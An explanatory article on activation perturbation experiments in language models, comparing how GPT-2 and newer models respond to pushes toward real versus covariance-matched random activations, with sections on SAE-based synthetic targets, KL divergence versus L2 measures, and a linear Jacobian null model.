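# How language models respond to random perturbations and to perturbations toward real activations

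## What is perturbed, in which direction, and how is the effect measured?

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer, and uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). In an activation perturbation experiment, a researcher changes one of these lists partway through, lets the remaining layers run as usual and measures how much the result changes. Since 2024, a small group of researchers has used this method to compare a change in a random direction with a change of the same size toward an activation that the model produced on another text. If a smaller change is enough to affect the output in the second case, some directions may matter to the model's computation while others act as noise. Researchers have defined "random" and "the same size" in several ways, and these choices affect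 whether the comparison is fair.

### The residual stream and patching

Today's language models are mostly transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer then reads the vector and adds two results to it, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and one from a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on a single position:

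h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The stream's vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an old model used in much of this work, and 4,096 in OLMo-7B.

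A real activation is a residual-stream vector that the model produced while processing actual text. An experimenter can write any other 768 numbers into the stream, but most such vectors are unlike any that text produces. Researchers work with directions because the individual entries mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

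Researchers use activation patching to put an altered vector into the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces the activation at a chosen place with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that is evidence that the patched activation carried information about the landmark.

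Perturbation experiments also overwrite an activation, but with an altered version of the original. The experimenter runs the model on a text and saves a real activation x from an early layer, called the base activation, along with the late-layer state and the output. The experimenter then computes an altered vector x′ from x, runs the model on the same text with x′ in place of x, and compares the two runs. Most of these experiments patch only the last token position. Because attention passes information only forward through the text, activations at earlier positions don't change.

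### Two ways to move an activation

Straight perturbation adds a multiple of a direction d:

x′ = x + αd

The direction has length one, so α is the distance moved, and two perturbations with the same α have equal size. Distance here is Euclidean distance, or the L2 norm, written ‖·‖, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) uses perturbations of this form.

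The length of a perturbation is easier to interpret when compared with the typical norm of activations at that layer or the typical distance between them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical norm of about 56 for activations entering layer 1 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0), and moves them in 100 steps of 0.5. At layer 6, Lee and Heimersheim measured a mean distance of 81.59 between two real activations and moved activations by up to 101. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, 2024), the first report to compare random directions with directions toward real activations, gives the direction the same norm as the base activation x and scales it by α from 0 to 1, so α = 0.5 is a step half the length of x.

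Perturbations of equal distance can produce vectors of different lengths. The vector gets shorter if the step points partly against x and longer if it points partly along x. Length matters because transformer layers normalize their input, or rescale it to a standard size, before using it, and the same added component makes up a larger share of a short vector than of a long one. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that normalization is also why real activations lie close to a hypersphere, the many-dimensional version of a sphere's surface.

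Spherical perturbation stays on that surface. It rotates x by an angle θ toward d and keeps the norm fixed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write it as

x′ = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to x. (They call the angle α, which invites confusion with the straight α.) Equal size now means equal angle. For a single base activation, equal angles are also equal distances, since the rotation moves the tip of the vector by 2‖x‖ sin(θ/2): 30 degrees on a vector of norm 56 comes to 29 units. Across base activations of different norms the two notions come apart. The formula also throws away whatever part of d lies along x. Every rotation by θ removes the same amount of the base activation, (1 − cos θ)x, whichever way it goes.

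Two perturbations are equal in size in a third sense if they cover the same fraction of the distance to their targets. Janiak and colleagues interpolate in a straight line between two real activations A and B, using A + α(B − A), so α = 0.5 is the midpoint however far apart A and B are. Giglemiani and colleagues used both fixed steps and steps proportional to the target's distance, because a greater distance can by itself delay the response.

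### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers are interested in directions because a direction may correspond to a feature, a property that the model represents and uses, such as the language of a text or the gender of a person in it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a feature (any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron) and tentatively favors the last. In the paper's account, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. There is good evidence that many features work this way. The claim that all of them do is more speculative, and the perturbation experiments mostly assume it.

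Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features whose directions are not exactly at right angles interfere with each other. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1 (0 is a right angle, 1 is the same direction), a feature present at strength 10 also registers at strength 1 along the other's direction. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate this when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, because there is then little interference and nonlinear operations can filter out small amounts of noise.

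A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z of nonnegative numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

z = σ(Ex + b),  x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives a common training objective, which is to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on the sum of the entries of z, weighted by λ. Each column of D corresponds to one entry of z and gives a direction in the residual stream, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls the feature's decoder direction. This kind of objective favors good reconstruction but does not measure whether the language model's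 later layers use the direction. Heimersheim and Mendel wanted a perturbation test partly because they worried that SAEs might pick up what is frequent in the training data instead of what the model computes with.

### The families of directions

The simplest choice is an isotropic random direction, drawn uniformly from all directions in activation space. However, real activations have a mean well away from zero and vary far more along some directions than others, so an isotropic direction lies mostly along directions in which they vary little.

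A covariance-matched random activation is a vector drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The covariance records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The experimenter computes both from many real activations (32,000 in the case of Giglemiani and colleagues). The random activations then have the right spread in every direction, but they lack any finer structure, such as clusters or the sparse make-up that the theory of features predicts.

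Two kinds of endpoint, real and covariance-matched, and two ways of subtracting give four families:

- A **real difference** is r − x, the direction from the base activation to a real activation r from an unrelated text. Heimersheim and Mendel call it "real-other".
- A **covariance-matched difference** is c − x, from the base activation to a covariance-matched random activation c. This is what the same report means by "random".
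- A **real mixture** is r₁ − r₂, the direction between two real activations, neither of them the base.
- A **covariance-matched mixture** is c₁ − c₂, built in the same way from two random draws. The mean cancels, which leaves a random direction stretched like the cloud of real activations.

Lee and Heimersheim introduced the mixtures because a difference direction always contains −x, so moving along it partly deletes the base activation. They justified subtracting activations by supposing that an activation is a constant offset plus a sum of features. Subtraction then removes the offset and leaves a weighted sum of feature directions. However, some of the weights are negative, and a feature pushed below zero may not correspond to anything the model represents. Heimersheim and Mendel estimated that the difference between two real activations contains a couple of hundred features, about half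 of them negative, and called such differences "poor man's feature directions".

A contrastive direction is meant to isolate one concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They subtract the activations within each pair, average the differences and scale the average to length one. Averaging tends to cancel whatever varies from pair to pair and leave the consistent difference. As a control, they average 30 differences between randomly paired activations. They call the result a "random-difference" direction, but in the terms used above it is an average of real mixtures. They use "mixture" differently, for a weighted blend of two directions.

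Principal component directions are computed from the covariance of real activations alone, without reference to any concept. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of most variation at right angles to the first, and so on. An SAE decoder direction is a column of D, and the choice of column matters. Lee and Heimersheim chose features that were inactive on the text at hand, so that the perturbation would activate a feature that was off. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the 33 most active features across a sample of 10,000 short texts.

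Three dimensions are enough to show how a difference and a mixture come out of the same points. Let the base activation be x = (3, 0, 0), and let two other real activations be r₁ = (0, 3, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 3). The real difference toward r₁ is (−3, 3, 0), which at length one becomes (−0.71, 0.71, 0). The real mixture r₁ − r₂ is (0, 3, −3), or (0, 0.71, −0.71). Now take a straight step of length 1 along each:

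- along the difference, x′ = (2.29, 0.71, 0), with norm 2.40;
- along the mixture, x′ = (3, 0.71, −0.71), with norm 3.16.

Both steps have the same size, but the first removes nearly a quarter of the base activation's only nonzero entry, while the second leaves that entry unchanged. Rotating by 30 degrees instead gives (2.60, 1.50, 0) and (2.60, 1.06, −1.06), which reduces the first entry equally in both cases. The mixture is exactly perpendicular to x only because of the numbers chosen here. With real activations, a mixture can by chance point partly along x or partly against it, whereas a difference direction between vectors of equal norm always points partly against x.

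### Measuring the response

One can measure the effect at the model's output or just before it. At the output the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token distribution P and the perturbed one Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)], summed over all tokens t

KL divergence compares the model's original next-token distribution P with its perturbed distribution Q. It is zero when the two agree and grows as Q takes probability away from tokens that P favoured. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and a perturbation moves their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.55. KL divergence measures the change in the model's predictions, but its slope is zero at zero perturbation, so its curve looks flat for small perturbations even if the model has no special robustness.

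The other common measure is the L2 distance between the late-layer residual streams of the perturbed and original runs. Giglemiani and colleagues preferred it because KL curves tended to obscure the activation plateaus they were studying, which are ranges of perturbation sizes over which later layers or the output change little. L2 distance has no natural unit, and its values can't be compared across models or layers. It also counts changes that don't affect the prediction.

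To compare directions, researchers often reduce each curve to a plateau-breaking point, the smallest distance or angle at which the response exceeds a chosen threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel set the threshold at a KL divergence of 0.5, slightly less than in the two-token example above. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions but dropped it because the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive crossed it at tiny angles. They now set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the lower of the two peak responses, so their angles can be compared only within a pair. Any rising curve, even a straight line, has a plateau-breaking point, so the number alone does not prove there is a plateau.

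Heimersheim co-wrote all five of these perturbation studies, and even so their set-ups differ:

| Study | Model | Place of perturbation | Movement | Main response measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Mendel | GPT-2 small | Input to layer 1, last of 10 tokens | Straight and spherical | KL divergence; late-layer L2 distance |
| Giglemiani and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Input to layer 1, last of 10 tokens | Straight, up to 50 units | L2 distance after the final layer: step of steepest rise, or step at which it passes 20 |
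| Lee and Heimersheim | GPT-2 small | Input to layer 6, all positions in 128-token texts | Straight, up to 101 units | Mean KL divergence; mean L2 distance at layer 11 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Qwen2 and OLMo, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | After the first layer, last token | Straight line between two real activations | L2 distance after the last layer, relative to its value at the far end |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Gemma-2-9B and five others | Layer 2, usually last of 5 tokens | Spherical, with a straight version as a check | L2 distance at the second-to-last layer, median over 30 texts |

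Averaging the curves can also change the apparent result. If every curve jumps sharply but each at a different distance, their mean rises smoothly. Lee and Heimersheim, who averaged over about two million tokens, acknowledge that the mean may hide the shape of individual curves. The curves they inspected individually followed the average pattern less clearly.

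## What happened when GPT-2 was pushed toward real and random activations?

In July 2024 Heimersheim and Mendel posted an interim report comparing real and random targets, from work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Heimersheim ran the experiments and Mendel advised. They asked readers to point out mistakes and trivial explanations. That September Giglemiani and colleagues at LASR Labs, a London programme, published a larger version of the study. Heimersheim supervised it, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. Both studies used the same early layer of GPT-2 small and short texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

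Based on a theory of error correction, Heimersheim and Mendel expected a real activation to be a special starting point, from which small pushes have little effect. They also expected the direction toward another real activation to be special, so that a push along it takes effect sooner. The evidence for each claim is the length of a plateau, but either claim could be true without the other, and they tested the claims in separate experiments.

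### Changing the starting point

In the first experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel started from either real activations or covariance-matched random activations, and pushed all of them toward other covariance-matched random activations. They measured the KL divergence between GPT-2's output after each push and its output from the same starting point, unperturbed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees when they started from a real activation, but began to rise immediately when they started from a random one.

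Turning a vector of norm 56 by 40 degrees moves it about 38 units, nearly as far as the typical distance between two activations at this layer, which is 40 to 50 units (the two studies give different figures). Only one kind of starting point had a plateau, even though the researchers used KL divergence for both, so the fact that KL curves always start out flat can't explain the contrast. The contrast also appeared in the L2 distance and cosine similarity of late-layer activations.

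The meaning of this contrast is less clear. GPT-2 would hardly ever produce a covariance-matched random activation, so its training put no pressure on it to behave steadily around one. Heimersheim conceded that these results might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". Lawrence Chan, who had co-written a paper on the theory behind the test, argued in a comment that any model that behaves correctly should have plateaus around real activations. For example, if a model is given the same exam question after different sets of worked examples, its activations will differ a little, but its answer should stay the same.

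### Changing the direction

The second experiment started only from real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel pushed these toward either real activations from unrelated texts or covariance-matched random ones, and scaled all the directions to the same length. In every example they plotted, the KL divergence jumped earlier in pushes toward real activations, whether they measured the push by distance or by angle.

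Heimersheim also reduced each curve to the angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5. This angle separated real from random directions "reasonably", but the histograms overlapped more than the curves had suggested, and he wondered whether the curves were an optical illusion. Isotropic random directions had much less effect than covariance-matched ones, so a study with only an isotropic baseline would have found a much bigger gap between real and random directions. In September 2024 he added a note that he was less confident in the directional result, because Lee and Heimersheim had found a flaw in the baseline that might explain most of it.

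The researchers also tested whether sensitivity peaks in the direction of a real activation, meaning that GPT-2 responds at a smaller angle in that direction than in any neighbouring one. They put one real target and two random targets at the corners of a triangle and filled in the rest with blends of the three. At each point, they measured the angle needed to reach a KL divergence of 0.5. The real corner needed the smallest angle, so it appeared to be a local maximum of sensitivity.

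That map is weak evidence that sensitivity peaks at the real direction. The main experiment had already found that real targets take effect sooner than random ones, so sensitivity had to fall somewhere between the real corner and the other two, and a steady slope would give the same picture as a peak. The map also covers only two ways of leaving the real direction in a space of 768 dimensions, so sensitivity could still rise in other directions. Heimersheim expected that it would. If the difference between two real activations is a blend of many features, turning toward any one of those features should increase sensitivity, so there should be about as many directions of increase as there are features in the blend.

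Heimersheim reported in a reply to Chan that the gap between real and random targets disappeared when he perturbed the twelfth and last layer of GPT-2 instead of the second. The gap therefore depends on the layers in between and not on the final conversion of activations into probabilities. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, later found a similar dependence in a bigger model, GPT-2 Large. When they moved from one real activation to another, the plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper as they left more layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Some pairs of texts gave fairly straight curves with no plateau.

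### A thousand perturbations of each kind

The July report showed curves for individual texts but did not give the average size of the gap. Giglemiani and colleagues measured it by moving each of 1,000 base activations toward a randomly chosen real activation and toward a covariance-matched random one, in 100 steps of 0.5 units. For every run, they recorded the step at which the late-layer L2 distance rose most steeply, which they called the blowup.

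The blowup came at step 41.11 on average (standard deviation 10.40) for pushes toward real activations and at step 52.49 (standard deviation 10.21) for pushes toward random ones. These steps correspond to distances of 20.6 and 26.2 units, so a push toward a real activation needed about 22 percent less distance.

The sample is large enough that the sampling error of each mean is only about a third of a step, so chance can't account for a gap of that size. But the individual runs overlap a good deal. The means are little more than one standard deviation apart, and a run toward a real activation that is one standard deviation slower than average has its blowup at 25.8 units, almost exactly where the average random run does. The team measured the overlap with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical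 and 1 if they do not overlap. Here it was 0.45. Guessing the kind of target from the blowup step alone, with a single cut-off, would be right at best 72 or 73 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing.

In the team's second version, with steps proportional to the target's distance, the steepest rise came 51.65 percent of the way to a real target (standard deviation 7.42) and 64.89 percent of the way to a random one (standard deviation 10.50). Targets of both kinds were about 40 units away on average, so these percentages correspond to about 20.7 and 26.0 units, which agree closely with the first version. The two groups are more clearly separated on this scale, with a KS statistic of 0.62.

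The team also tried other ways of locating the change. In this table the fixed steps are 0.5 units each, and the relative steps are percentages of the way to the target:

| What marks the change | Fixed steps: real | Fixed steps: random | KS | Relative steps: real | Relative steps: random | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest rise in L2 distance | 41.1 | 52.5 | 0.45 | 51.7 | 64.9 | 0.62 |
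| Measure based on area under the L2 curve | 41.9 | 52.7 | 0.43 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 0.59 |
| First departure of the L2 curve from a straight line | 24.2 | 29.8 | 0.22 | 30.0 | 36.3 | 0.27 |
| Steepest rise in KL divergence | 45.5 | 58.5 | 0.47 | 56.3 | 71.8 | 0.69 |

Real targets come first in every row. KL divergence separates real from random targets best, but it also exaggerates the step-like shape of the curves. The team found that moving the activation in a straight line just before the model converts it into logits still gives a step-like KL curve, even though no later layer could produce a plateau.

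The KL row suggests that the 40-degree plateaus in the July plots were longer than average. The steepest rise in KL came after 29 units on average for random targets. If the base and the target both have norm 56 and are 40 units apart, moving 29 units along the line between them turns the vector by about 31 degrees, though this conversion is rough.

The mean of about 50 percent toward real targets is weak evidence about how sensitive the model is to real directions. Both ends of each line are random draws from the same pool, and a jump 40 percent of the way from activation A to activation B is 60 percent of the way from B to A. So if the late-layer state makes one sharp jump on each line, the average will be near the middle whatever the model's sensitivity. The 64.89 percent mean for random targets is more informative, because it means that the jump between a real activation and a random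 one is, on average, closer to the random end.

That could be because GPT-2 is less sensitive to the direction, or because a real target has a plateau of its own and a random target may not. The line enters a real target's plateau well before reaching the target. If random targets don't have one, the early blowup toward real targets would partly be the starting-point effect again, this time at the target.

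This problem affects the first departure from a straight line less, because the departure comes earlier, while the activation is still closer to the base. A push toward a real activation still reaches this point in about 19 percent less distance than a push toward a random one (12.1 units against 14.9). But the KS statistic falls to 0.22, and the best single cut-off would correctly tell real targets from random ones only 61 times in 100. This measure also has a weakness. It counts a departure once the slope has changed by more than 10 percent of its initial value, so a curve that starts out steep can bend more before it counts.

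In these data, GPT-2 responds to perturbations toward both random and real activations. The L2 curves rise in a roughly straight line from the first step until the blowup, with a slope that varies from run to run. The blowup toward a random target comes on average about two thirds of the way there, and it usually comes sooner, by about a fifth of the distance, when the target is real. The evidence comes from one layer of one small model, at the last token of very short texts.

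### Targets built from SAE latents

Giglemiani and colleagues ran the comparison mainly to find out how real activations differ from covariance-matched random ones. If an activation is just a collection of the features an SAE finds, an artificial collection of the same kind should behave like a real activation. So they built synthetic targets out of SAE latents, the entries of the SAE's list z. An average real activation at this layer has about 21 active latents, and the strongest makes up about 49 percent of the total.

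All the recipes start from the base activation's active latents, keep their strengths and swap in other latents:

- **Synthetic-random** targets use latents chosen at random.
- **Synthetic-baseline** targets replace each latent with one that is active about equally often across texts.
- **Synthetic-structured** targets also copy some of the geometry. The new strongest latent has a cosine of about 0.42 with the old one, since 0.42 is the average cosine between two real activations (measured from the SAE's decoder offset). Each of the other new latents then has the same cosine with the new strongest latent as the one it replaces had with the old.

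The steepest rise in L2 distance came at these points, with KS statistics that compare each kind of target with real ones:

| Target | Mean fixed step | KS | Mean relative step | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.1 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Synthetic-structured | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 49.6 | 0.28 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic-random | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Covariance-matched random | 52.5 | 0.45 | 64.9 | 0.62 |

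With fixed steps, the structured targets nearly match real ones, but the cruder targets do not. The team concluded that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents" and that how the latents relate geometrically also matters.

The relative steps make the second half of that conclusion less certain. On that scale all three recipes land between 55 and 57 percent, and the crudest matches real targets slightly better than the structured one does. The paper's text ranks the crudest recipe behind the other two, which does not fit its own numbers. The structured recipe produces targets nearer to the base activation than the baseline recipe does, and with a nearer target the blowup comes after fewer units. Much of the advantage from copying the geometry may therefore come from the targets being closer. On both scales, targets built from SAE latents take effect sooner than covariance-matched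 random ones, though with fixed steps the difference is very small for the crudest recipe.

The team then used the synthetic activations as starting points. They pushed real, synthetic-baseline, synthetic-structured and random activations toward random targets, 1,000 times each, and recorded when the late-layer L2 distance passed 20. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The plateaus were less flat for synthetic-structured and random activations, which were about equal, and least flat for synthetic-baseline activations.

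Errors in the SAE can't explain the missing plateaus. When the team passed real activations through the SAE, the reconstructions had plateaus too, and as targets they were almost indistinguishable from the originals with fixed steps (mean 41.5, KS 0.02). The plateaus were missing because of how the latents were chosen. So a structured synthetic activation can be almost as good a target as a real one at a fixed distance, but no better a starting point than a randomly drawn one. This means that the properties that make GPT-2 respond early to a push toward an activation are not enough to make it stable around that activation.

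Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since found plateaus around real activations in all six newer models they tested. The contrast with random activations is now less clear-cut. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and measured the speed of the response, meaning how much the result changes per degree of rotation. Through a single layer, they found no significant difference between real and covariance-matched random activations, and both were in regions of low speed.

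Rotating from one activation to another and following the result through several layers revealed a difference between real and covariance-matched activations. Two real activations had a barrier between them, a stretch where the response sped up. Two covariance-matched activations generally shared one low-speed region with no barrier. When a real pair and a covariance-matched pair are picked at random, the real pair has the higher barrier 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model.

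This evidence suggests that a random activation lies in a stable region but doesn't have a separate one of its own. That fits the late blowups toward random targets in GPT-2, where the line to the target may contain no second plateau. It is harder to reconcile with the July 2024 report, in which the output started to change as soon as the researchers moved a random activation. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Finlayson and colleagues followed the barriers through only a few middle layers of much larger models, while the GPT-2 experiments ran through nearly the whole network.

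## How much would a linear model of the response predict?

Some of the differences researchers found in GPT-2 could appear in a system with no features and no error correction. When the change in its input is small enough, any smooth function responds in proportion to the size of the change, and nearly always more strongly in some directions than in others. This linear model is the natural null hypothesis for the perturbation experiments, and we can work out its predictions with a little algebra.

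### The response to a random direction

Let x be the base activation and f(x) the late-layer state that follows from it. For a small perturbation v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ Jv

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every late-layer entry with respect to every early-layer entry. J describes the network only near x, so a different base activation has a different J.

Any such matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, one for each dimension of the stream, whose outputs are also perpendicular. J stretches the first by a factor σ₁, the second by σ₂, and so on. These factors are the singular values of J, and each is the gain for its direction. A step of length one along the first direction moves the late-layer state by σ₁.

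An isotropic random direction of length one has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along each of the d input directions. Its mean squared response is therefore the average squared singular value:

E‖Jv‖² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d²) / d

Suppose a stream of 768 dimensions has 20 directions with gain 10 and 748 with gain 1. The mean squared response to a random direction is (20 × 100 + 748 × 1) / 768, or about 3.6, so a typical response is about 1.9. Any direction inside the 20-dimensional sensitive subspace gives a response of 10. Random directions give similar responses, about two thirds of them between 1.7 and 2.1, because nearly all of them have only two or three percent of their squared length in that subspace.

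If the threshold for a plateau-breaking point is a late-layer distance of 20, a step inside the sensitive subspace reaches it after 2 units and a typical random step after about 10.6. The linear model therefore produces a roughly fivefold gap in plateau-breaking points even though it has no plateaus.

### Directions that follow the covariance of real activations

Isotropic directions are a special case. Let v have mean zero and covariance Σ, the covariance of real activations. Its mean squared length is tr(Σ), the trace or sum of the diagonal entries, which is the total variance. Its mean squared response is tr(JΣJᵀ). Dividing one by the other gives the mean squared response per squared length:

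tr(JΣJᵀ) / tr(Σ)

If Σ is the same in every direction, this reduces to the average squared singular value. Otherwise the result depends on how much activations vary along the sensitive directions. In the example, the typical response to a unit step is 1.9 when all directions have equal variance. It rises to 6.4 if the 20 sensitive directions have 25 times the variance of the rest, and falls to 1.05 if they have one twenty-fifth of it. The network is the same in all three cases, so a difference in response between isotropic and covariance-matched directions can be a purely linear effect.

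A linear model predicts the same mean squared response per squared length for real and covariance-matched mixtures. A real mixture r₁ − r₂ and a covariance-matched mixture c₁ − c₂ both have mean zero and covariance 2Σ. Nothing else about the two distributions enters the formula, and the factor of 2 cancels. Clusters, sparse features and other properties that real activations have but a normal distribution lacks therefore make no difference. A gap on this quantity would require a nonlinear response or a choice of directions that depends on the base activation.

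Difference directions give the same result. Let μ be the mean activation and Σ the covariance of activations. For a real target r and a covariance-matched target c, the differences r − x and c − x both have mean μ − x and covariance Σ. With a fixed Jacobian J, both therefore give a mean squared response of tr(JΣJᵀ) + ‖J(μ − x)‖². So the covariance of activations and a fixed Jacobian can't explain why GPT-2 responded sooner to real targets than to covariance-matched ones, regardless of how the measured gap changes when mixtures replace differences.

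This argument equates only averages of squares, whereas experimenters usually scale each direction to length one and then average the plateau-breaking points. If most real mixtures gave a weak response and a few gave a very strong one, while the random mixtures all gave about the same response, the averages of squares could agree while the average plateau-breaking points differed, even if the response were entirely linear. A strict test of the linear account would compare the squared slopes at the start of the curves, weighted by the squared lengths of the original directions.

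### Why KL divergence starts out flat

The linear model also predicts the shape of each curve. Late-layer L2 distance should increase in a straight line from zero. KL divergence should follow a different curve because of how it compares probabilities.

Write δ(t) for the change in the logit of token t. The softmax function turns the original distribution P into Q(t) = P(t)e^δ(t) / Z, where Z is the sum of P(t)e^δ(t) over all tokens. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

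KL(P‖Q) = log Σ P(t)e^δ(t) − Σ P(t)δ(t)

For small changes, both terms begin with the average logit change, so this part cancels. What remains is

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Var_P(δ)

which is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. If the logits change in proportion to the distance α, their variance grows with α², so doubling a small perturbation quadruples the KL divergence.

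Curvature inside the network doesn't alter this starting behaviour. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the second derivative of the KL divergence at zero perturbation depends only on the network's first derivatives. Two networks with the same Jacobian and the same output at x therefore have equally flat KL curves near zero, even if only one has a plateau further out.

The earlier two-token example, in which the probabilities moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6, gives a sense of the shape. Suppose that the logits move toward that endpoint at a constant rate:

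| Share of the logit change | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

At the halfway point the KL divergence has reached only a fifth of its final value, although nothing in this model dampens the perturbation. This fits the step-like KL curves that Giglemiani and colleagues found when they perturbed GPT-2 just before the unembedding, the conversion into logits. They suggested that the logarithm in the KL formula, or the softmax, produces the step. A KL plateau is therefore evidence of robustness only if it is flatter than these curves.

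The formula also explains why KL divergence and L2 distance can rank directions differently. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes both the squared L2 distance between logits and the KL divergence for small changes as sums over pairs of tokens. Squared distance weights all pairs equally, while KL divergence weights each pair by the product of its two probabilities, so almost only pairs of plausible tokens count. A perturbation that changes the logits of thousands of implausible tokens can therefore produce a large L2 distance with hardly any effect on the prediction.

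*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that the quadratic approximation is only local and that the true KL divergence can be larger or smaller. In the two-token example, the approximation gives 0.30 at the endpoint, where the true value is 0.55. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested how well the approximation holds in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed activations along 64 isotropic directions, at 14 distances from 0.3 to 128, and compared the KL divergence with the quadratic prediction. The two agreed closely at 60 percent of the models' depth.

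This is good evidence that a linear model describes much of the response to isotropic noise. But the prediction grows by a factor of about 180,000 over that range of distances, so even a close overall match could hide a modest plateau. A perturbation at 60 percent depth also passes through fewer layers than the early-layer perturbations in GPT-2.

Shafran and Geva call the square root of Var_P(δ), for a step of length one, the capacity of a direction. In the quadratic approximation, the KL divergence reaches 0.5, the threshold that Heimersheim and Mendel used, at a distance of one divided by the capacity. A difference in capacity alone would therefore produce a difference in plateau-breaking points. Shafran and Geva compared isotropic directions with difference-in-means directions, a type of contrastive direction, which they computed from texts that express a concept and neutral texts. The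 contrastive directions had 90.4 percent more capacity than the isotropic ones, so they would need only a little over half the distance to reach the same small KL divergence. Linear probes, which are directions trained to detect the same concepts, had 37.6 percent more capacity than the isotropic directions.

### How uneven are the gains in real models?

Several studies have measured the gains of real Jacobians and found them very uneven, as in the example with 20 sensitive directions. A convenient summary is the effective number of directions, which equals k when k directions share all the squared gain equally.

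In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied together the Jacobians of all the layers in each of three models to get the linear map from the first layer's input to the last layer's output. Shafran and Geva measured the map from an activation to the next-token distribution and took medians over several depths.

| Study | Model | Effective number of directions |
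|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | OLMo 3 7B | 42 |
| Shafran and Geva | Gemma-2-9B | 24.8 |
| Shafran and Geva | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 |
| Shafran and Geva | Mistral-7B | 30.1 |
| Shafran and Geva | Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.3 |

The residual streams of these models have between 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions. The two studies use different formulas for the effective number. For the 768-dimensional example, the first formula would give 96 and the second 38, so the example's gains are no more concentrated than those of real models.

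In Shafran and Geva's models, the sensitive directions make up 0.7 to 1.2 percent of the stream's dimensions. If the sensitivity were spread evenly over them, a step inside that subspace would have 9 to 12 times the effect of a typical isotropic step. Sensitivity was most concentrated in early layers, where the effective number of sensitive directions was only 8 to 13. Most of the plateau experiments perturb early layers. An isotropic baseline is therefore very weak, and almost any direction related to the model's computation should have a larger effect.

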